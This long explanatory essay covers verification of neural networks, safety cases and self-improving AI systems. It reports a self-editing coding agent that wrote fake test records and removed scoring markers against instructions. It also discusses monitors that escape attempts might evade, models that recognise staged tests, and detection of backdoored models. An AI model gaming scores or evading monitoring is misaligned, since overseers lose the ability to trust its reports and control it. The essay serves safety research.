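### Estimating behaviour without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is trying to produce such estimates. Eric writes in *ARC progress update* that in 2025 ARC settled on the more specific goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling does.

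*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers a network whose output is fed to a catastrophe detector. If the detector outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, its average output over random inputs to the network is the probability of a catastrophe. A test that finds no catastrophes gives only an upper limit on that probability, so ARC wants to calculate the average from the weights instead.

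A single unit shows how this could work. Suppose its input z is the sum of many small, unrelated contributions and follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of ReLU(z) is then 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random samples would typically be wrong by about 0.06. If a catastrophe happens whenever z exceeds 5, the bell curve formula gives a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million, but a million random samples would probably include no cases.

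Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes estimates of this sort for whole networks with several layers. If the layers are wide, the method estimates the network's average output more accurately than sampling does, without running the network.

But these networks have random weights, like a network before training. The contributions to each unit are therefore nearly unrelated, whereas training creates the relationships that make a network useful or dangerous. ARC treats the result as a first step and expects trained networks to be much harder to analyse. A bell curve is also often least accurate at its extremes, where rare catastrophes would be.

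*Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, also describes ARC's broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle. The principle is that if sampling can estimate some quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. The algorithm may use an explanation of how the network works, but somebody has to find that explanation first. Finding it may sometimes be impossible in practice, because theorists have shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can contain behaviour that no efficient test reveals.

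ARC's approach might help with models that recognise tests, because it calculates from the weights and doesn't need to stage anything. jamesrahenry, in *Predicting a network without running*, quotes ARC's view that a sufficiently capable system is unlikely to fall for "honey-pots", meaning staged opportunities to misbehave. The calculation still requires a description of the situations the model will meet in use, and somebody has to specify what counts as a catastrophe to build the catastrophe detector.

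ARC has offered prizes for methods that estimate a network's outputs from its weights. Its executive director, in *Returning to ARC*, calls the search for explanations that can detect misalignment "an ambitious bet".

### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about a network's outputs doesn't cover what happens when the system acts on them. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to include those consequences in the proof. The colleagues included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who had helped create Reluplex.

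Under one proposal, designers would write a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, and other people could check that proof. The proof might rule out harm or put an upper limit on its probability.

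For example, a robot travelling at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where μ measures its wheels' grip on the floor and g is 9.8 m/s². In a world model with a dry floor, where μ is 0.5, a robot moving at 2 metres per second stops in 0.41 metres, so a designer could prove that it always stops within 1 metre. On a wet floor where μ is 0.1, the robot needs 2.04 metres, even though the proof contains no mistake.

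Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such gaps will prevent formal verification from protecting against the threats that worry people most. Proofs are about mathematical models, he points out, and nobody has models of the human body or society accurate enough to support strong guarantees. Even with a good model, people would need extremely detailed measurements of the world to use it.

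Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee holds only relative to the world model, but designers can build that model on cautious assumptions. If they assume only that μ is at least 0.1, they can still prove that the robot stops within 1 metre, as long as its speed never exceeds 1.4 metres per second. This limit makes the robot slower, but the proof now covers wet floors. Supporters also expect AI to help write the models and proofs, which would otherwise take people a very long time.

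This reply works well for robots and other machines if engineers already understand their physics. It is less convincing for a chatbot, because nobody has an equation for how a sentence will affect everyone who might read it. If the world model allowed for every possible effect, the chatbot would be permitted to say almost nothing.

### Checking what a system produces

The verifier in such a scheme can examine each of the network's outputs and accept only those it can prove correct. This is often much easier than analysing the network itself. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right with one multiplication.

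Mathematicians can use programs called proof assistants to check every step of a formal proof. If the proof assistant is sound and accepts the proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions, even if an opaque network wrote every line. Programmers can check AI-written code the same way when they can state precisely what the code should do.

The property to be proved must be stated carefully. A programmer who asks for a sorting program might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the programmer must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A network that has learned to satisfy checkers might well exploit the loophole in the first requirement.

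Vibecheck, for example, came second in the verification competition. Two researchers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. The organisers could test the counterexamples it found by running the networks on them, without trusting its code. They had no such check for the 1,947 proofs it claimed in the main track, though they recorded no errors. They hope to require every tool in future to supply proofs that another program can check.

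This method suits mathematics and much of programming, but not most advice, because nobody can write a precise test for whether it is correct. Designers also learn little from a correct program about what else an agent did while writing it.

### Safety cases

When nobody can prove a claim about a system, developers can instead make a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that the argument must be defensible. A safety case can combine proofs about small components with test results and monitoring records, and it sets out which claim depends on which evidence.

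The kind of safety argument that works depends on what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that existing models lacked the abilities needed for some severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so testing for those abilities was enough. Once a model has them, its developer needs evidence about how it will use them or whether safeguards can contain it.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying the idea to training, after the break-in at Hugging Face had shown that a model can do harm before its release. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", but admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear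 power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the proposed procedure. The documentation covers how the developer trains the model to behave well, isolates it and monitors it. Someone from another team then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert.

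The dissenting report addresses a known weakness of safety cases. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* includes the criticism that asking people to argue for safety encourages motivated reasoning. It also quotes the researcher Joshua Clymer, who found that thinking about safety cases made him clearer about the risks, including failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen in use. A safety case forces the developer to explain why it believes such failures won't happen, though it doesn't make them easier to find.

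OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) had reported by 18 November that the company had introduced safety cases. OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access and depends heavily on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet fully rely on a model to behave well. It uses several layers of protection so that one can stop what another misses.

How much the layers help depends on whether they fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that isolation fails to stop 1% of escape attempts and monitoring misses 10%. If the failures are independent, 0.1% of attempts get past both. But if the attempts sophisticated enough to defeat isolation also tend to evade monitoring, as many as 1% could get past both. A safety case that multiplies the two percentages therefore needs evidence that the failures are independent, which is less likely if agents cooperate or recognise the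 monitors.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was not sure that OpenAI's proposal would be enough, but thought that fully carrying it out would be a large improvement on current practice. Its effectiveness depends heavily on who judges the argument. The reviewers with a veto are OpenAI's own executives, though the proposal would give auditors enough access to check the claims.

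OpenAI has since suggested common standards for the industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross set capability thresholds. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded human understanding. Their proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants criteria that focus on whether people can monitor the models. It has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so safety cases for later thresholds may need a different kind of evidence.

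## Learning systems that improve their own designs

Anyone who writes a safety case for a training run has to explain how the training works, which is harder if a machine did much of the design. Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good both expected machines to help design themselves, and AI companies now use models to write code, run experiments and look for faults in other models. As a result, designers may understand their systems even less, unless the same models can explain what they have built.

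### Turing and Good

Turing said that a computer could help write its own programs, predict the effects of changes to its own structure, and adjust its programs after observing its own behaviour. He was replying to some critics who said that a machine could never be the subject of its own thought, and he called these abilities "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams".

In his plan for teaching a "child" machine, Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution, partly because an experimenter doesn't have to rely on random mutations. An experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will help.

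An experimenter who tries a thousand random changes and keeps the best one has a better machine but may not know why it is better. Finding the cause first would let the experimenter predict which other machines the same change would help.

Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* took the idea much further in 1962. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby for many times the cost, and a baby Newton for slightly more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also thought a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead.

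I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People would need to invent nothing else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

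The argument makes the first step plausible, but an explosion also requires that later gains not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first new machine is 10% better than its designer, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines then level off at about 21% better than the original. If every gain is 10%, the eighth new machine is more than twice as good as the original. Turing described a similar threshold for ideas. He compared them to neutrons entering an atomic pile, where the disturbance each neutron causes dies away if the pile is small but keeps growing if it is large enough. He asked whether a machine could be "supercritical" in the same way, meaning that one idea would lead to more than one other.

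Good did not expect people to follow all of a machine's reasoning. In a note to the 1962 essay, he proposed calling a machine's decision a "judgement" when its designers and programmers did not fully understand the logic behind it. He thought reinforcement was liable to produce such judgements.

### Changing only what it can prove

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and a formula for the utility it should maximise. While one part of the program works on ordinary problems, another searches for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would bring more expected utility than continuing to search. When it finds such a proof, it makes the switch. The new program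 can replace any part of the old one, including the part that searches for proofs.

The machine compares switching now with continuing to search, which prevents it from switching too early. Suppose a change available now would bring 100 units of utility, but the machine would get 110 if it kept searching and made a better change later. If the axioms are true, it can't prove that switching now is better, so it keeps searching.

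Such a machine would help a designer a great deal, because every change would come with a proof that another program could check. But the proof covers only what the axioms describe, as with the robot on the wet floor. Gödel also showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so the machine would have to pass up some good changes. In practice, the bigger difficulty is finding useful proofs. To prove that a new way of training a neural network would help, the machine would have to predict what the training would do, and nobody knows how to do that for a large network.

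### Why a proof-based machine can't simply trust its successor

There is a further problem if the new program also acts only on what it can prove. Suppose both programs use the same axioms and rules of logic, T. The old program can't check every action the new one will take, because a better program will find proofs that the old one hasn't found. It can verify only that the new program requires a proof in T that an action is safe before taking it. To approve the new program on that basis, the old one needs the general principle that if T proves an action is safe, the action is safe.

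The mathematician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why T can't supply this principle. Löb's theorem holds that if T proves "if T proves S, then S", T also proves S. For example, if S is "erasing all the files is safe" and T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T also proves that erasing all the files is safe.

1. A technique of Gödel's makes it possible to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S".
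2. If T proves L, it can also prove that it does, because checking a proof is mechanical. These two facts together give S, so T proves S.
3. T can carry out the reasoning in step 2, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
4. By assumption, T can go from "T proves S" to S. It therefore proves "if T proves L, then S", which is equivalent to L.
5. T has now proved L, so by step 2 it proves S.

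The argument does not depend on whether erasing the files is safe. A machine that adopted the general principle within T could therefore prove that any action was safe, and its proofs would be worthless.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to machines that modify themselves. One way around the obstacle is to give each successor weaker axioms. If T₁ consists of T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, a machine using T₁ can trust one that uses T₀. Repeating this step gives T₂, T₃ and so on. But a machine that starts with T₁₀ can approve a chain of only ten successors, each with weaker axioms than the last, whereas Good wanted each machine to be better than its designer.

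Despite this obstacle, a machine can still prove that a particular change is harmless, for instance that a faster way of multiplying gives the same answers. It can also accept evidence short of proof, as people do when they hire someone with a good record.

### Keeping what scores well

The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces proof with testing. It starts with an archive containing one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the program that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A language model reads records of the agent's attempts at programming tasks and suggests a change, which the agent makes by editing its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still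 edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks drawn from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. On a second benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model's weights stayed the same, and the gains came from changes to the surrounding program, which got better tools for viewing and editing files and began trying several solutions before choosing one. People can read these changes, which also helped when the agent used a different language model.

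The method depends on the score, and one agent cheated to get a perfect one. Some agents had been writing fake records of running and passing tests. The researchers asked the system to fix this, and scored each agent using special markers in the records that distinguished real tool use from invented output. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to. The researchers caught this because they could trace every change to the code. A similar trick hidden in a network's weights would be much harder to detect.

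AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works in a similar way. An engineer supplies a program and a way to score it, Google's Gemini models propose edits, and the system builds on versions that score well. One program it improved multiplies large tables of numbers during Gemini's own training. The new version was 23% faster and shortened the training by 1%, which implies that the program had taken up only about 5% of the training time.

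AlphaEvolve therefore helped to train the models it runs on. This is an example of a learning system improving its own design process. For the improvement to sustain itself, though, the time saved would have to lead to another saving at least as large, which seems unlikely if each saving is only 1%. Engineers can also check this sort of change easily, because the new routine must give the same results as the old one, but they have no such test for a change meant to alter a model's behaviour.

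### Automated research at Anthropic

Most figures for how much AI contributes to AI research come from companies that sell AI. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In a system card the same month, the company reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

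Two months later, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned share sale. In the new version, which thezvi quotes, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic based the warning on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company had not found any current model to be over the threshold, but was still evaluating the data.

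The warning in Anthropic's prospectus may be overcautious, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The prospectus also has to attract investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded from the earlier version that the company's core business plan was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic therefore had a reason to make rapid progress sound close.

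The prospectus also reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and that in the three months to the end of that month, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. These are company figures too, and they measure the volume of code rather than its quality. Research also involves much more than writing code.

Suppose that writing code takes up half of a researcher's time, and AI makes that half 45 times faster. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.5/45, or about 51%, of the original time, so the pace of research roughly doubles. Making the coding even faster would hardly help, because the other half would take as long as before. METR's estimate that abilities inside Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 is compatible with such a bottleneck, but also with other explanations, such as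 more computing power.

Faster progress doesn't by itself show that each improvement leads to another at least as large. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives some evidence of feedback on a small scale. Progress was slower when Zhang's team had the original agent make the changes instead of the improved agents. Outsiders can't run that comparison on an AI company, where budget, staff and chip supply have also been growing.

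Anthropic may not recognise an acceleration in time either. UA.News reports that the company has not always recognised past accelerations immediately. According to Infobae, the data Anthropic uses to measure its pace arrive late, so the company might identify a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

### Editing weights directly

The systems described so far change programs or training procedures. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could also change another model's weights directly, without gradient descent.

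Their main example was Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tended to get stuck repeating itself. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* reports that 85 of its first 96 answers to mathematics questions ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra could analyse the weights with Python and run the model on practice questions in up to 50 rounds. It traced the repetition to a direction that two layers were adding to the activations, and removed that direction from their weights.

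If d is a direction of length 1 and w is a list of weights, the edit replaces w with w − (w·d)d. For example, with d = (1, 0) and w = (3, 2), the result is (0, 2). The edited weights contribute nothing along d, but their effect in directions perpendicular to d stays the same.

Astra changed 131,072 of Qwen's weights, about 0.016% of the total. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of its answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. Similar edits to Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely repeated itself, raised its score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. This difference fits Astra's explanation of the fault and suggests that the edit let Qwen use abilities it already had. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites critics who say the gain also shrinks sharply under other settings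 for how the model picks its words.

In this case Astra seems to have traced a cause, as Turing's experimenter would. But finding a good edit doesn't always require an explanation. In *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), Qwen reads statistics about some of its own weights and proposes a change, such as multiplying a block of them by a number. A fixed program tests the change on practice questions and keeps it if the model gets enough additional answers right. The edited model then proposes the next change.

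In the best of many runs, the edited model scored 62.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, up from 11.8%. Six runs that the researchers had chosen in advance gained 24.7 percentage points on average.

The model's explanations of its edits were mostly useless. In its most successful single proposal, it multiplied a block of weights by −1.979, a number it had just read in the statistics for another block. According to its explanation, someone had multiplied the weights by this number by mistake and the edit undid the error, but undoing a multiplication requires division. The edit nevertheless produced a model that scored 61.0%. The full explanation for another successful edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", which the model had copied from an answer to a practice question.

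The model's choice of weights was no better informed. 62% of its valid edits were to the first layer when the list of weights followed the order of the layers, compared with 2.9% when the researchers shuffled the list. On GSM8K, random edits with the same selection procedure did as well as the model's edits from the shuffled list. On MATH-500, random search with the same number of attempts found no improvement, while the model's edits reached 17.3%, so its choices were of some use there.

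Ling and colleagues also tested whether the feedback helped. In one version, the original model proposed all the edits, and only the copy that answered the questions changed. On average, this version did about as well as the one in which the editor was edited too. Although the system improved itself, there was no clear sign that it got better at doing so.

*Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) uses a fixed algorithm, with no language model, to make such edits in many kinds of model, including language models with 27 billion weights or more. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that improves a benchmark score may have come from search rather than understanding. A developer can't tell which from the score alone.

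Turing had also wanted a machine to predict the effects of changes to itself. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, built small systems that altered their own parts, recorded what happened and learned to predict the results of changes they had not tried. When the systems tested 56 pairs of parts instead of 4, their average prediction error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. But using these predictions to choose changes did not work significantly better than a simpler method based on remembered results. The systems also did not reliably detect parts whose effects depended on each other.

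### Falling behind or catching up

The pessimistic argument is that designers will understand even less when machines help to write the specification. At present, designers at least know what they asked for, even if they can't derive what training will produce. If a model writes the training code and chooses the experiments, people may no longer know the specification in any detail. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent ten minutes a day reading the code they contributed. If they now contribute 45 times as much, reading it at the same speed would take seven and a half hours a day.

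Optimists reply that models can also interpret learning systems. In the OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023, GPT-4 wrote descriptions of GPT-2's neurons, and a second copy of GPT-4 used those descriptions to predict the neurons' activations. People would take far too long to do this for every neuron. Goodfire's agents later did similar work on a much larger scale.

The best recent example of a machine explaining a network involves a network that a machine also wrote. Takehi and colleagues had asked Astra to write the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout. Goworek's team at the Alan Turing Institute repeated this, then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the network into an ordinary program. The two models could analyse the weights but were told not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions the researchers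 tested. They also showed that the network worked out where the ball would land and ignored the bricks.

A computer can check this result by comparing the moves, so accepting it doesn't require trusting Astra or Claude. But the network was unusually easy to explain, because only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero and Astra had designed it from a rule-based plan. When Goworek and colleagues asked for a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task with no obvious rules, Astra's attempts were right 49.6% of the time, compared with 96.7% for a network with the same structure after ordinary training.

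*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) found a similar advantage in edits to existing language models. Most of the finished edits did about as well as fine-tuning, and the researchers could find the intended change in the weights. They conclude that the method adds "legibility, not accuracy". A designer might choose it for that legibility, though so far it applies only to narrow tasks.

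Astra was worse at explaining networks that people had trained in the usual way. Goworek and colleagues gave it the weights of networks trained on three games, two of them newly invented. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a hole and hits the mole there. Astra correctly found nine holes in a three-by-three grid and named the game in all three attempts. But it wrongly inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it and should avoid the action for hitting. People can see the same grid in a simple chart of the first layer's weights.

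*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) reports much the same limits across 42 tasks. The leading agents it tested could read small networks, but could not yet repair language models or distinguish an impossible edit from a difficult one. In the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez says that Astra's abilities probably emerged only because it had been trained on earlier experiments by people. The models Astra repaired were also thousands of times smaller than Astra itself.

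### Who checks the explanation

It is easier to identify a faulty model than to explain what is wrong with it. Goworek and colleagues trained small language models to write gibberish whenever they saw a certain keyword. They then gave Astra the weights of one of these poisoned models and of a clean one, with no way to run either, and asked which was poisoned.

| What was wrong with the model | Right answers | Chance of doing at least as well by guessing |
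|---|---|---|
| Poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Extra weights that made it lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | 1% |

Astra never identified the keyword or correctly described the bad behaviour. For models poisoned throughout training, it named a few rarely used tokens as the trigger, but these were probably traces of the gibberish. For models poisoned afterwards, it usually concluded, wrongly, that someone had trained the model to stop writing early. Someone who checked only whether Astra had picked the right model would have given it a perfect score in the first test and believed a false explanation.

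The researchers knew the explanations were wrong because they had planted the poison themselves. A developer who doesn't know what is wrong has to test an explanation by checking its predictions. Running the model on ordinary text would soon show that it doesn't stop early, but would probably not reveal the real trigger, because the keyword would be unlikely to appear.

People can check some explanations without understanding the network or trusting the machine that explained it. A program can compare moves in a game or verify each step of a proof, and people can test a description of a neuron by using it to predict the neuron's activations. The claim that a model contains no other hidden tendency is much harder to check, because it doesn't predict what the model will do on any particular input.

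In August 2026, Anthropic reported on its automated alignment researchers, AI agents that work on how to make models behave as their developers intend. They extend the problem from single networks to research. The agents could run many more experiments than people have time for, but people still have to decide what counts as success. If they use a score, they need to check for gaming like that of the agent that removed the markers, and if they rely on a convincing argument, they need to be able to follow it.

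A second model could check the first. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the second model isn't proving that its own kind of reasoning is sound. But two models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. It is better to use models from different companies, as in the Breakout experiment, which also required the programs to match the network's moves.

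People already rely on models to check models. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote most of the code that Goworek and colleagues used to evaluate the same model families, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has independently reviewed the code. According to UA.News, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build Claude's successors without meaningful human oversight or understanding. The company is considering changes to its safety policy that would keep people in charge of this work.
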